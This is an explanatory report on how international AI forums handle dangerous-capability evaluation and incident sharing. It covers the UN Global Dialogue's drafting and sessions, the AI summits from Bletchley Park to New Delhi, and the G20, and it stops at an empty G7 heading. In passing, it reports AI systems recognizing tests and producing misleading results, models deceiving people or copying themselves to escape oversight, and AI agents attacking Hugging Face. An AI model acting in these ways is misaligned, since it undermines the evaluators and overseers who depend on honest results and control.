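# How international AI forums set agendas for dangerous-capability evaluation and incident sharing

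## The forums and the two agenda items

International AI forums are standing or recurring meetings in which governments discuss artificial intelligence. They range from a United Nations dialogue open to all 193 member states to talks between two governments, and none has authority over the others. Each forum has to decide whether, when and how to discuss two subjects that touch on national security: testing AI models for dangerous abilities, and telling other governments about serious AI incidents. Both mainly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

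Very few countries build such models. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 experts, says that American and Chinese companies control almost all of the leading ones. It adds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess them. A government with frontier companies at home therefore sees an agenda item as a request to disclose, while most others see the same item as a chance to learn about systems that they use but cannot inspect.

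### Who meets where

Every forum has a mandate, the text that creates it and defines what it may discuss and produce. A meeting usually ends with an outcome document, which may be a declaration, a joint statement or a summary by the chairs.

The widest forum is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted that August, sets out its mandate and also set up the scientific panel. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Companies, universities and civil society groups take part alongside governments. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. Participants do not negotiate. Two co-chairs, one from a developed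 and one from a developing country, identify the main topics and write a summary in their own name.

Other forums meet by invitation, which can extend beyond governments. The G7 brings together seven wealthy democracies and the European Union. At its June 2026 summit in Evian, France, the heads of several AI companies joined a working session for the first time, according to the G7 Research Group. The G20 also includes China, India, Brazil and other large economies, and the United States hosts its summit in Miami in December 2026. A separate series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The governments there commissioned a scientific review, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed.

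The main technical forum is a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Many of the institutes have since changed their names, and so has the network. A UK government press release of December 2025, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, announced its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security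 Institute (AISI), describes the guidance, which covers how to define what a test is for, make results comparable, and draw out a model's full ability.

The most prominent bilateral forum is between the United States and China. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI with an incident channel, through which either government can quickly warn the other of a serious AI incident. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as also expecting the two governments to exchange best practices for testing models before release.

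Track II dialogues are unofficial talks between experts from different countries, such as the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023. Because the talks are unofficial, participants cannot commit their governments, but they can try out ideas that an official could not raise without clearance.

### What the two items are

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a weapon or breaking into computer networks. In a simple version, specialists write 100 questions and answers about the steps in making a biological weapon, and testers mark the model's responses against them. Suppose the model gets 83 right. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from ISED, the Canadian ministry that houses the country's AI safety institute, works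 through an example with a score of this size. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74 to 89, so a rival model that scores 87 may be no more capable.

Refusals complicate scoring because a model may refuse a question it is able to answer. To find out what a determined criminal could extract, testers rephrase a request, sometimes hundreds of times, or try a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's safeguards. These tests measure both what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. However, the UN panel warned that leading systems are getting better at recognizing when they are being tested and at producing misleading results. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

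An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. How governments define the term in detail determines who has to be told about an event. The 2026 attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI tools, is a clear case. An agent's failed attempt to break into a network is less clear, since schemes differ on whether near misses count. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) also asks how much financial or physical damage an event must do to qualify, and what it means for an AI system to "cause" it.

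People who discuss "cooperation on incidents" often mix up activities that need quite different mechanisms. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates these activities most clearly. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
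|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After a qualifying incident, within a set period | While the incident unfolds |
| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containing and repairing the damage |
| Who | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The developer's own teams and the parties affected |

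According to the brief, a scheme built for one purpose can undermine another. If a company's remarks in a sharing group can trigger a legal duty to report, the company will say less there. A duty to report also doesn't provide the staff to act on the reports. The members of this body are the companies that would have to file the reports, and the brief's preference for narrow definitions suits them. The distinction between sharing and reporting is still sound, and it applies to governments with one adjustment. Incident reporting assumes an authority that can demand a report, and no such authority exists above states. An incident channel between governments resembles reporting in that a specific event triggers it, but the receiving government cannot compel a fuller account.

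### Why governments hesitate

Some evaluation material is itself dangerous. A good test of weapons knowledge may need detailed questions and answers on how to make weapons, and ISED notes that publishing a record of successful jailbreaks would give the public a step-by-step guide to attacking the model. The Canadian guide still makes openness the default, and suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer who must fix the fault.

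Evaluation results also have commercial and strategic value. Thurnherr argues that leaked findings can point a rival towards research it had not thought promising, and a company that sees its secrets spread may stop cooperating with the institute that tested its model. The second risk is greatest where the law does not require companies to hand anything over.

Rivalry between states makes this worse, and in 2026 it affected even allies. Shortly before the Evian summit, President Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models on national security grounds. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that G7 leaders then discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to restore some access. A government that restricts a model like this will probably guard the test results as well. The American safety institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation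 and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). One legal expert the AP interviewed sees a wider push to treat model safety as a security matter requiring secrecy. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

Incident reports expose weaknesses more directly. A detailed account of a break-in at a frontier company describes the vulnerability the intruder used, and if that account leaked, it could help another intruder steal the company's model. Thurnherr would therefore keep such reports out of the institutes' network by default, but considers discussion of how to *define* an incident safe for everyone.

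Those who report incidents also risk being blamed for them. After the Hugging Face attack, Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible rather than "a bunch of agents", and repeated his view that developers should be liable for what they build (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*). Liability may well make companies more careful, but it also gives them a reason not to report incidents. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear penalties or lawsuits. Governments are probably reluctant too, since warning others about an accident at a domestic company also means admitting that domestic oversight failed.

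A government can plan an evaluation and take its time deciding what to release. An incident happens without warning and may already be harming other countries, so the longer a government waits to share information about it, the more harm the delay can do.

### Listing, company and result

The claim that a forum "has AI safety on its agenda" can mean a great deal or almost nothing, because governments decide separately whether to list a topic, who will discuss it, and what result to ask for.

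The UN Dialogue's mandate lists safe, secure and trustworthy AI first among its seven topics, though it does not name evaluations or incidents. Participation is as broad as it could be, but the Dialogue produces only a non-binding summary that no government negotiated. By contrast, the institutes' network works only on evaluation and has ten members, most of them represented by technical staff. It produces guidance that testers can use.

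At Evian, the G7 heads of government named frontier models in their *Leaders statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026). They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss opportunities and risks, and the G7's cyber expert group to improve information sharing "as appropriate". The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) uses the same phrase to qualify its promise to share research results. This wording leaves each government to decide what to share.

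These choices can substitute for one another in bargaining. Because opposing a topic's listing looks obstructive, a government that dislikes the topic can accept the listing and press for a weaker result or for discussion in a smaller group.

### How a topic gets put off

Governments and chairs who do not want to settle a security topic at a given meeting can leave it out of the mandate, fold it into a broader theme, move it to a side event, pass it to a technical group, discuss it in closed session, or postpone it to a later meeting.

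Leaving a topic out of the mandate is the hardest of these to undo. The UN General Assembly confined the Dialogue and the scientific panel to the non-military domain. Its separate resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, covers armed forces and leaves out civilian AI. A model that can break into computer networks concerns both hospitals and armies, so a frank discussion of its test results could go beyond the scope of either resolution. Only the Assembly can change these limits, and its next scheduled opportunity is a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement from which the Dialogue grew, during the session that opens in September 2027.

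A gentler way to play down a topic is to fold it into a broader theme, where it stays on the programme but shares speaking time with other topics. For the Geneva meeting, the organizers grouped the seven topics into four clusters and put safe, secure and trustworthy AI in the same cluster as the compatibility of national rules. Moving a topic to a side event takes it off the main programme. Geneva had 59 side events, and the United Nations describes one strand that covered AI safety, cybersecurity, disinformation, certification, multilingual models and climate resilience. Delegations can attend a side event without having to take a position.

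Passing a topic to a technical group, as the G7 did with its cyber experts, may not delay it. Specialists can handle details that heads of government cannot, and a small group can exchange material that would be unsafe to share in a full plenary. But the group's conclusions may never reach anyone with the power to act on them.

Closed sessions involve a similar trade-off, because people speak more freely about their own weak points but outsiders have little to check afterwards. At Evian, for example, the leaders and company chiefs discussed access to frontier models and the threat of cyberterrorism over a working lunch. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, objected to presidents and technology executives sitting at a table while the rest of the world looked on. She co-led the safety session at the UN Dialogue a week later and was arguing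 for that forum.

Negotiators can postpone a decision with or without setting a date. The General Assembly left it to the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, which meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, to agree on priority areas for AI governance. The United States and China likewise agreed on the incident line first and left decisions about which dangers it should cover to later talks.

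## How the United Nations dialogue chose its first topics

The UN has published drafts of the Dialogue's mandate, its planned programme and a transcript of its safety session. Readers can use these to trace dangerous-capability evaluation and incident reporting from the first negotiating paper to the result. The mandate names neither topic, but both came up at the meeting under the heading of interoperability, which here means that different countries' rules, tests and technical systems can work together.

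### Drafting the mandate

When UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, they agreed to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI but left the details for later. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on those details in 2025, starting from a UN paper. The *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) proposed that the Dialogue share good practice and capacity-building programmes, explore what AI could do for development and human rights, and help make different rules compatible. It did not list safety among the Dialogue's topics and left risk to the scientists on the panel, who would assess it and give early warnings about fast-moving technologies.

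The first draft resolution, in March, kept this division of labour. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) commented on the draft paragraph by paragraph and welcomed non-binding outcomes, because delegates could then compare experience instead of negotiating over wording. Safe AI was added to the Dialogue's tasks only in May, as the second-to-last item, according to *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) by CADE, a project that supports civil society groups in digital policy.

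The table tracks the drafts on safety, capacity-building (helping countries get the computing power, skills and institutions AI requires), and the text governments would eventually have to agree on.

| 2025 draft | Safe AI | Capacity-building | Text for governments to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Not among the Dialogue's tasks | Sharing of programmes | None |
| March | Not among the Dialogue's tasks | Sharing of programmes | None |
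| May | Second-to-last task | Sharing of information, finding gaps | A declaration for the General Assembly to adopt |
| Early June | First of six topics | Two words: "capacity gaps" | A chapter in the review of the Compact |
| July | First of seven topics | A long clause that includes computing power | A negotiated declaration |
| August (adopted) | First of seven topics | The same long clause | "Common understandings", reached through consultations |

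Another draft, in late June, called for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) reports that this idea was contentious, and the next draft replaced it with the declaration. Over the summer, governments lengthened the list of topics and weakened the text that would follow from it. This outcome fits the bargain in which a government accepts a topic's listing and presses for a weaker result, though the drafts don't show who traded what.

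Capacity-building gained the most detail. The UN General Assembly draft of early June covered it in two words. The July draft had a clause of about 40 words on access to AI applications and high-performance computing in developing countries. It also added a seventh topic, on open-source models. The text on safe AI remained a single phrase, "the development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems". Delegations that wanted shared tests of dangerous abilities had to argue that this phrase covered them, while those that wanted computing power could now cite agreed language.

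The limit to civilian AI became stricter over the same weeks. The early June draft only described the Compact as dealing with the non-military domain. The late June UN General Assembly draft applied the limit to the resolution itself, and the July draft extended it to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue.

The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025. Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, and said that the group's flexibility in the talks should not be taken as a compromise on its core priorities, above all capacity-building. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the panel's scientific independence and the presence of companies and civil society in the Dialogue. The UN's summaries of the two statements do not mention testing or incidents.

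A launch meeting followed in New York that September. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that China sided with developing countries there and warned against AI governance becoming a game for wealthy nations. The United States stayed away, although Microsoft and Meta took part.

### The consultation and its ranking

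Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia to the UN, co-chaired the first session. Before choosing its main topics, they held thematic, regional and online consultations and invited written submissions by 30 April 2026. The South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) responded to a letter the co-chairs sent on 18 March. The United Nations counted 1,532 submissions from organizations and individuals.

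The form combined open questions with a checklist. In one open question, respondents had up to 300 words to say what would make the first Dialogue a success. CCIA (2026), an American technology trade association, answered that industry should take part on an equal footing with governments. In the checklist, which the OECD (2026) submission reproduces, respondents could tick up to four of the resolution's seven topics as priorities for urgent action. "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" was a single box, so respondents could not use the checklist to ask specifically for work on testing or incidents.

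Some respondents raised these matters in their open answers instead. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, offered the AI incident data it already collects. CFG, a European think tank, wanted the co-chairs to commit to a group of government experts on common audit methods before the second session. Others focused more on the process. For example, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposed working towards a global roadmap.

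Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in their submissions, IT-Online reported when the Dialogue opened. Most of the other groups, including civil society, universities and companies, ranked safety first, according to Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue*. Transparency, accountability and human oversight scored well across the groups.

This ranking is weaker evidence than it seems. Compare the Cloud gives no percentages and no number of government replies, so the gap between the groups could be wide or narrow. The ranking probably comes from counting ticks on the checklist, so a government that ticked capacity-building may well have ticked safety too. Respondents also chose whether to take part. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* notes that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and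 that civil society sent more than any other group. A total across all groups would therefore lean towards the views of campaigners and charities.

The word "safety" is a further problem, because a respondent could tick that box with child protection, deepfakes or biological weapons in mind. Governments, taken together, put capacity-building ahead of safety, but this does not mean they opposed safety as a topic. The ranking also cannot show how many respondents in any group wanted governments to discuss dangerous-capability evaluation.

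### From seven topics to four clusters

López and Tammsaar did not have to settle the disagreement, because they kept everything. The UN's *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*, which they prepared, assigns each of the seven topics to one of four clusters:

- AI opportunities and implications, which had been a single topic in the resolution.
- Bridging AI divides, which combined capacity-building with open-source software, data and models.
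- Safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which combined safety with the interoperability of governance approaches.
- Human rights, which combined rights with transparency, accountability and human oversight.

The United Nations presents the clusters as a practical arrangement, based on feedback from governments, that does not reopen the agreed list of topics. But the clusters did change how much time each topic had. Safety, listed first in the resolution, came third in the programme and shared its session with interoperability. The draft also scheduled it at the same time as the human rights cluster, which included human oversight of AI. A delegation with only one AI specialist would have had to choose between them.

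The co-chairs then changed the safety cluster's subtitle. In the draft note it was "responsible and interoperable approaches". By May 2026 the UN was using "interoperability and compatibility of approaches", which follows the wording of the interoperability topic almost exactly. The new subtitle concerned the fit between national systems and did not refer to the conduct of developers or the safety of their models.

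The new subtitle influenced what the moderators asked in Geneva. According to the transcript, the UN's *Thematic discussion 3*, the first panel was asked about existing frameworks that could support interoperability, the drawbacks of fragmentation, and how to build interoperability in from the start. The second panel came closer to the two security items. Its moderator asked what countries must share across borders, and her examples included evaluation methods and reporting tools. No question covered what the most capable models can do or which results a government should disclose.

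This framing lets a government uneasy about security topics support compatible incident reports without promising to send any, and endorse common test methods without revealing any scores. That also makes it weak, because governments can agree on compatibility without agreeing to share anything.

### What speakers raised in the safety session

The session on 7 July lasted almost three hours. Costa Rica's minister Paula Bogantes Zamora chaired it with Rebecca Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups. Panellists had three minutes per answer, and the microphones switched off when speakers from the floor ran out of time. The UN made the transcript with speech-recognition software and does not treat it as an official record, so its exact wording is unreliable.

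Six of the 13 national governments that spoke raised testing or incident reporting directly. An adviser at the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry gave the fullest account of the problems with incident reporting. She said that separate monitors track failures voluntarily, that no law requires anyone to report to them, and that they do not recognize one another's work. As a result, regulators may not learn about a failure in another country before the same failure happens in their own. Costa Rica included incident reporting in a proposal for minimum compatibility before the next Dialogue.

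Latvia's delegate said that people gathering text for a European language model had to remove millions of articles that a coordinated disinformation network had planted to influence AI models. The delegate complained that there was no channel for warning others whose data might contain the same material, and wanted incident reporting to cover corrupted data as well.

Other speakers had different kinds of incident in mind. The Center for Responsible AI, at an Indian technology institute, called for structured reporting of real-world harm, especially where public bodies use AI. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, argued that a report should describe the people harmed as well as the model, because otherwise nobody can remedy the harm later. The speakers broadly agreed that incident reporting was worthwhile but had not agreed on what counts as an incident.

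France went furthest among the governments on evaluation. Its delegate said companies were already withdrawing models they judged too dangerous for anyone to use, and asked countries to address independent pre-release evaluation collectively. Britain's minister described the work of its AI Security Institute and of the institutes' network. A member of the UN scientific panel from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, went further than France, proposing that countries use common methods, share the results, involve independent testers, and block the deployment of systems whose risk exceeds a threshold set by the government.

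She also cited a joint exercise that shows how such sharing can work. Members of the institutes' network agreed on one method for testing language models, and each country applied it in its own languages. Comparing their findings gave them broader evidence than any one country could have produced. The exercise tested how well models handle different languages, and a test of that kind is far easier to share than a test of weapons knowledge.

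Pakistan's delegate argued that a small number of states and companies set the benchmarks for trustworthy AI through national safety institutes in which most countries have no voice. Everyone else then has to accept assurances they cannot check. Pakistan proposed developing safety norms at the UN and treating the ability to evaluate AI as part of safety. This position makes the split in the consultation look less sharp, since a government may want capacity-building partly to run its own tests.

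Speakers paid little attention to dangerous capabilities in the strict sense. Only the lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report* mentioned biological weapons, warning that models with better scientific reasoning could make serious attacks easier. She also pointed to cyberattacks and the difficulty of keeping capable agents under human control. The head of WITNESS, a human rights group that works on video evidence and deepfakes, urged the meeting not to focus on catastrophe. He argued that the most widespread harm had already arrived, because people could no longer tell what was real.

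Delegates occasionally raised subjects at the edge of the mandate. South Africa said that AI was entering defence and national security, and Pakistan asked for human oversight in both civilian and security uses. Nobody took up either point in the later discussion.

The transcript contains no statement by the US or Chinese government, so the two governments best placed to share test results or report a serious incident did not respond to the proposals. A speaker from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, described China's plans to deploy AI agents and set binding standards, but she did not speak for the government.

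### From the safety session to the summary

Both items made it through the first round of selection. In her closing remarks, Finlay listed independent third-party testing and incident reporting among the ways to build trust. Bogantes said that shared incident reporting could stop a failure in one country from harming people in another, and she asked for independent evaluation throughout a system's life. Their remarks were to inform a closing plenary and then the summary by López and Tammsaar. Participants could also write their own priority on a sticky note and hand it in at the door.

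In a summary published some time after the meeting, López and Tammsaar identified four areas of "emerging convergence". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces their wording. The first is that AI holds great promise if people weigh its opportunities against its risks. The second is that divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and closing them will take investment and cooperation. The third is that human rights, particularly the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

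None of the four areas mentions testing or incident reporting, although the fourth calls for "inclusive and interoperable approaches", which echoes the heading under which both items had earlier appeared. The co-chairs may still have addressed the safety session elsewhere in their summary. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* explains that the document also covers the main discussions, and a topic can appear there without counting as a point of convergence.

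Convergence is a hard standard to meet among 163 delegations. The co-chairs needed nobody's approval, but a government could still publicly reject a statement that overstated agreement. The co-chairs therefore had good reason to choose points that no delegation would dispute. Several governments had supported shared evaluation in a single session, but Pakistan had challenged the bodies that carry it out. No delegation had visibly disputed that developing countries need more computing power.

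On the first day in Geneva, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them, as Finlay recalled the next morning. The new initiatives he announced were a pledge on child safety and a network for capacity-building, and he pressed for a global AI fund and for openness about AI's environmental effects. Again, none of these concerned model testing or incidents. By contrast, incident sharing was one of the main AI subjects at the G7 a few weeks earlier, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

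Civil society groups tried to influence the summary by writing their own account. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* collected points that the groups thought the co-chairs should recognize, along with gaps in the discussion. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* records that their concerns included AI that worsens chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Anyone could try this, because the co-chairs could accept or ignore any submission.

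A chairs' summary cannot require a government to test a model, report an incident or even discuss either subject again. The UN defends the format by saying that every country can take part equally, without the constraints of a formal negotiation.

Under the resolution, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue must take earlier summaries into account when they consult governments on priorities, so supporters of a topic in the Geneva summary can cite that summary in 2027. The UN General Assembly also told the next co-chairs to consider contributions from other stakeholders, who can propose topics that were left out of the areas of convergence.

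### Plans for New York in May 2027

The second Dialogue will run back-to-back with a UN forum on science, technology and innovation for development, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed two ambassadors to co-chair the Dialogue, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. They have less than seven months to prepare, compared with eight for the Geneva Dialogue. South Korea belongs to the network of AI safety institutes, so Cha can draw on government staff who already work on evaluation.

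The four clusters need not be used again, because the UN decides the format for each session separately and invites governments and others to submit their priorities beforehand. The seven topics and the limit to civilian AI will stay in force because they are part of the resolution. The scientific panel will also present its next annual report.

Williams and Cha must also reach the "common understandings" on priority areas that will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact, a task López and Tammsaar did not have. Unlike a summary, which two co-chairs can write themselves, common understandings require governments to agree. The resolution does not specify the form of the text or a voting rule. If the co-chairs seek consensus, as the Assembly did when it adopted the resolution, a single determined government could keep evaluation or incident reporting out of the text, or insist on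 vaguer wording.

The Dialogue's future also depends on that review. More than 500 of the written submissions asked for the process to continue after Geneva, and the United Nations describes the Dialogue as a recurring annual event. But the resolution schedules sessions only for 2026 and 2027, and under it the Assembly "may" consider and decide on the continuation of the Dialogue's terms of reference during the review.

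## How host governments raise and drop security topics

The co-chairs of the UN Dialogue had to work with seven topics that the General Assembly had already chosen. The AI summits, the G7 and the G20 have no such list, so each host government has far more freedom to choose the topics. The host usually changes every year, and a new host can drop a topic that the previous one put first.

### What a host controls

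The host picks the theme, and the name of the AI summits has changed with it. Britain held an AI Safety Summit in 2023, France an AI Action Summit in 2025 and India an AI Impact Summit in 2026. G20 hosts have also shaped the agenda, over a longer period. In *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, Turobov (2025) examined 71 official documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that successive presidencies added their own subjects to a shared approach to AI. Argentina added education, Italy labour rights, and Indonesia tourism, including chatbots that could switch to disaster response. Turobov reads this as steady cooperation. The pattern also suggests that the subjects follow the host's own interests, and none of those three has much to do with testing models or reporting incidents.

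The host also draws up the guest list. iDNES.cz's *Washington doporučil zemím G20 další cla. Zúčastnili se i Musk a Zuckerberg* reports that the United States, the G20 host in 2026, did not invite South Africa, the previous host, to the finance ministers' talks. Officials prepare the leaders' text in working groups, so a topic that has no group reaches the summit without agreed wording. The host normally writes the first draft, and other governments have to argue for changes.

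A host still cannot impose a text on governments that object. At the same finance meeting, China had reservations about some paragraphs on trade, and the presidency issued the text as its own statement, with the support of every other member. Staying away is a weaker form of protest than objecting to the text. The United States boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, and the other members adopted a declaration anyway, with language on climate change that Washington opposed. A White House official called the process "shameful", according to Dawn's *G20 nations adopt declaration without US input*. The declaration treated AI mainly as a means to inclusive development. The United States, which had refused to join it, was the next host.

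Hosts cannot bind their successors either, and this has affected dangerous-capability evaluation more than any open refusal to discuss it.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The table compares what governments agreed on the two items at the first four AI summits.

| Text | Evaluation | Incidents | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Metrics and testing tools, as part of national policies | Nothing | 28 countries, including China and the US, and the EU |
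| Bletchley testing plan, 2023 | Testing before and after release; results shared "where relevant" | Nothing | A smaller group, without China |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, 2024 | Exchange or joint creation of evaluations, "where appropriate" | "Monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" | Ten countries and the EU |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Outside evaluation of models that could pose severe risks; work on thresholds | Nothing | 27 countries and the EU, without China |
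| Paris statement, 2025 | No new commitment | Nothing | About 60 countries, including China; the US and Britain declined |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | A voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks | Not among its seven principles | 88 countries and international organizations |

At Bletchley Park, every government present signed the declaration on the opening day. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Summit*, the signatories would focus on identifying AI safety risks of shared concern and building a shared scientific understanding of them. Evaluation metrics and safety-testing tools were part of a further aim, to develop national policies suited to the risks, which a government could do without sharing its test results.

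The next day, the UK government (2023) announced a plan that went further, under which governments and AI companies would work together to test new models for harmful capabilities, including those that threaten national security. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said companies should not "mark their own homework". Governments also aimed to share evaluation results and, "in due course", to develop common standards. China had signed the declaration but did not join the testing plan.

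Neither Bletchley text covered incidents. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen raised them in a supporting statement that Britain published with the testing plan. She wanted an investigation of every significant incident caused by AI errors or misuse, and an alert system fed by trusted sources. None of the other governments quoted beside her took up the idea.

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit six months later, and ministers there agreed the most detailed language on dangerous capabilities of any of the four summits. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) names two kinds of severe risk. A model might help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Ministers accepted a growing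 role in promoting credible outside evaluation of such models. They also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

Incidents appear only in the Statement of Intent that leaders of ten countries and the EU issued at the AI Seoul Summit (2024). It lists monitoring incidents among the steps that the signatories "may" take together. The ministers' statement, issued the next day with more than twice as many signatories, does not mention incidents.

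China is missing from both lists of names, as are Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley. Mexico and New Zealand joined the ministers' statement for the first time. The lists don't show whether a missing government refused to sign or sent nobody with the authority to sign.

France then changed the theme to "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The Paris statement commended the safety work of Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, but it did not contain the thresholds ministers had promised in Seoul. The United States declined to sign, and its vice-president, JD Vance, warned against paralysing the technology with regulation. Britain also declined, but because it thought the text had too little on national security and was unclear on global governance. A host that plays down security can therefore lose the support of governments that want more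 of it without gaining the support of those that want no international rules.

In New Delhi a year later, India gathered more endorsements for its declaration than any earlier host. Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026) lists the declaration's seven principles, which include skills, access to AI resources, energy efficiency and trustworthiness. On security, the signatories agreed that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects remains important" and pointed to voluntary measures led by industry. They also called for a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country could adapt. The benchmarks kept evaluation on the agenda, but governments no longer promised to test anything or share results with one another.

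The wording on security weakened between Seoul and New Delhi, while the number of signatories roughly tripled. The changes of host and American administration between Seoul and Paris probably explain more of this than the size of the group does. There is good reason to doubt that a bigger group always means a vaguer text, because India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia all signed the Seoul ministers' statement, which dealt plainly with biological weapons and self-copying models.

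### Where the security work went

Technical bodies continued to work on evaluation after the leaders' texts dropped it. The Seoul Statement of Intent led to the network of AI safety institutes, which has kept meeting regardless of each summit's theme. Britain's institute has led or co-led many of the network's activities, and Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) called it the only well-resourced one. The British technology secretary said in ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* that many countries wanted to learn from the institute's methods after it showed in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses.

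The leaders in Seoul had listed both incident monitoring and evaluation as possible joint work, but the institutes' network settled on evaluation. Officials and experts instead discussed incident reporting at events around the summits, where they could do so without negotiating a text.

AI Safety Connect, which holds meetings alongside each AI summit and the UN General Assembly, organized one such event in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarizes the discussion. When the moderator asked whether an international incident response centre should be a priority, Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, replied that coordinated transparency and incident reporting were the most important pieces of safety infrastructure to build now. He thought the OECD's work on a common reporting framework could eventually grow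 into such a centre.

Singapore's minister Josephine Teo compared AI testing with aviation, where authorities decide how far apart planes must stay on a runway only after long research and simulation. She wanted AI rules to rest on the same kind of evidence. She said small countries cannot dictate how foreign companies build their systems, but they can help develop tests and common standards. Malaysia's minister Gobind Singh Deo was more worried about enforcement, since standards achieve little in a country that has no agency to apply them.

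These proposals were more specific than anything in the declaration that governments issued at the same summit. But nobody at the session could commit a government to them, and the session had no official way to get proposals into the declaration.

Close allies can share information more privately. Under a renewed partnership announced in October 2026, Britain and Canada plan regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and evaluation methods, and may run coordinated evaluations. They will share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand, according to a government release in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Two governments that already exchange secrets can decide what to send without first having to agree, as a summit must, that anyone should send anything.

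### The G7 at Evian

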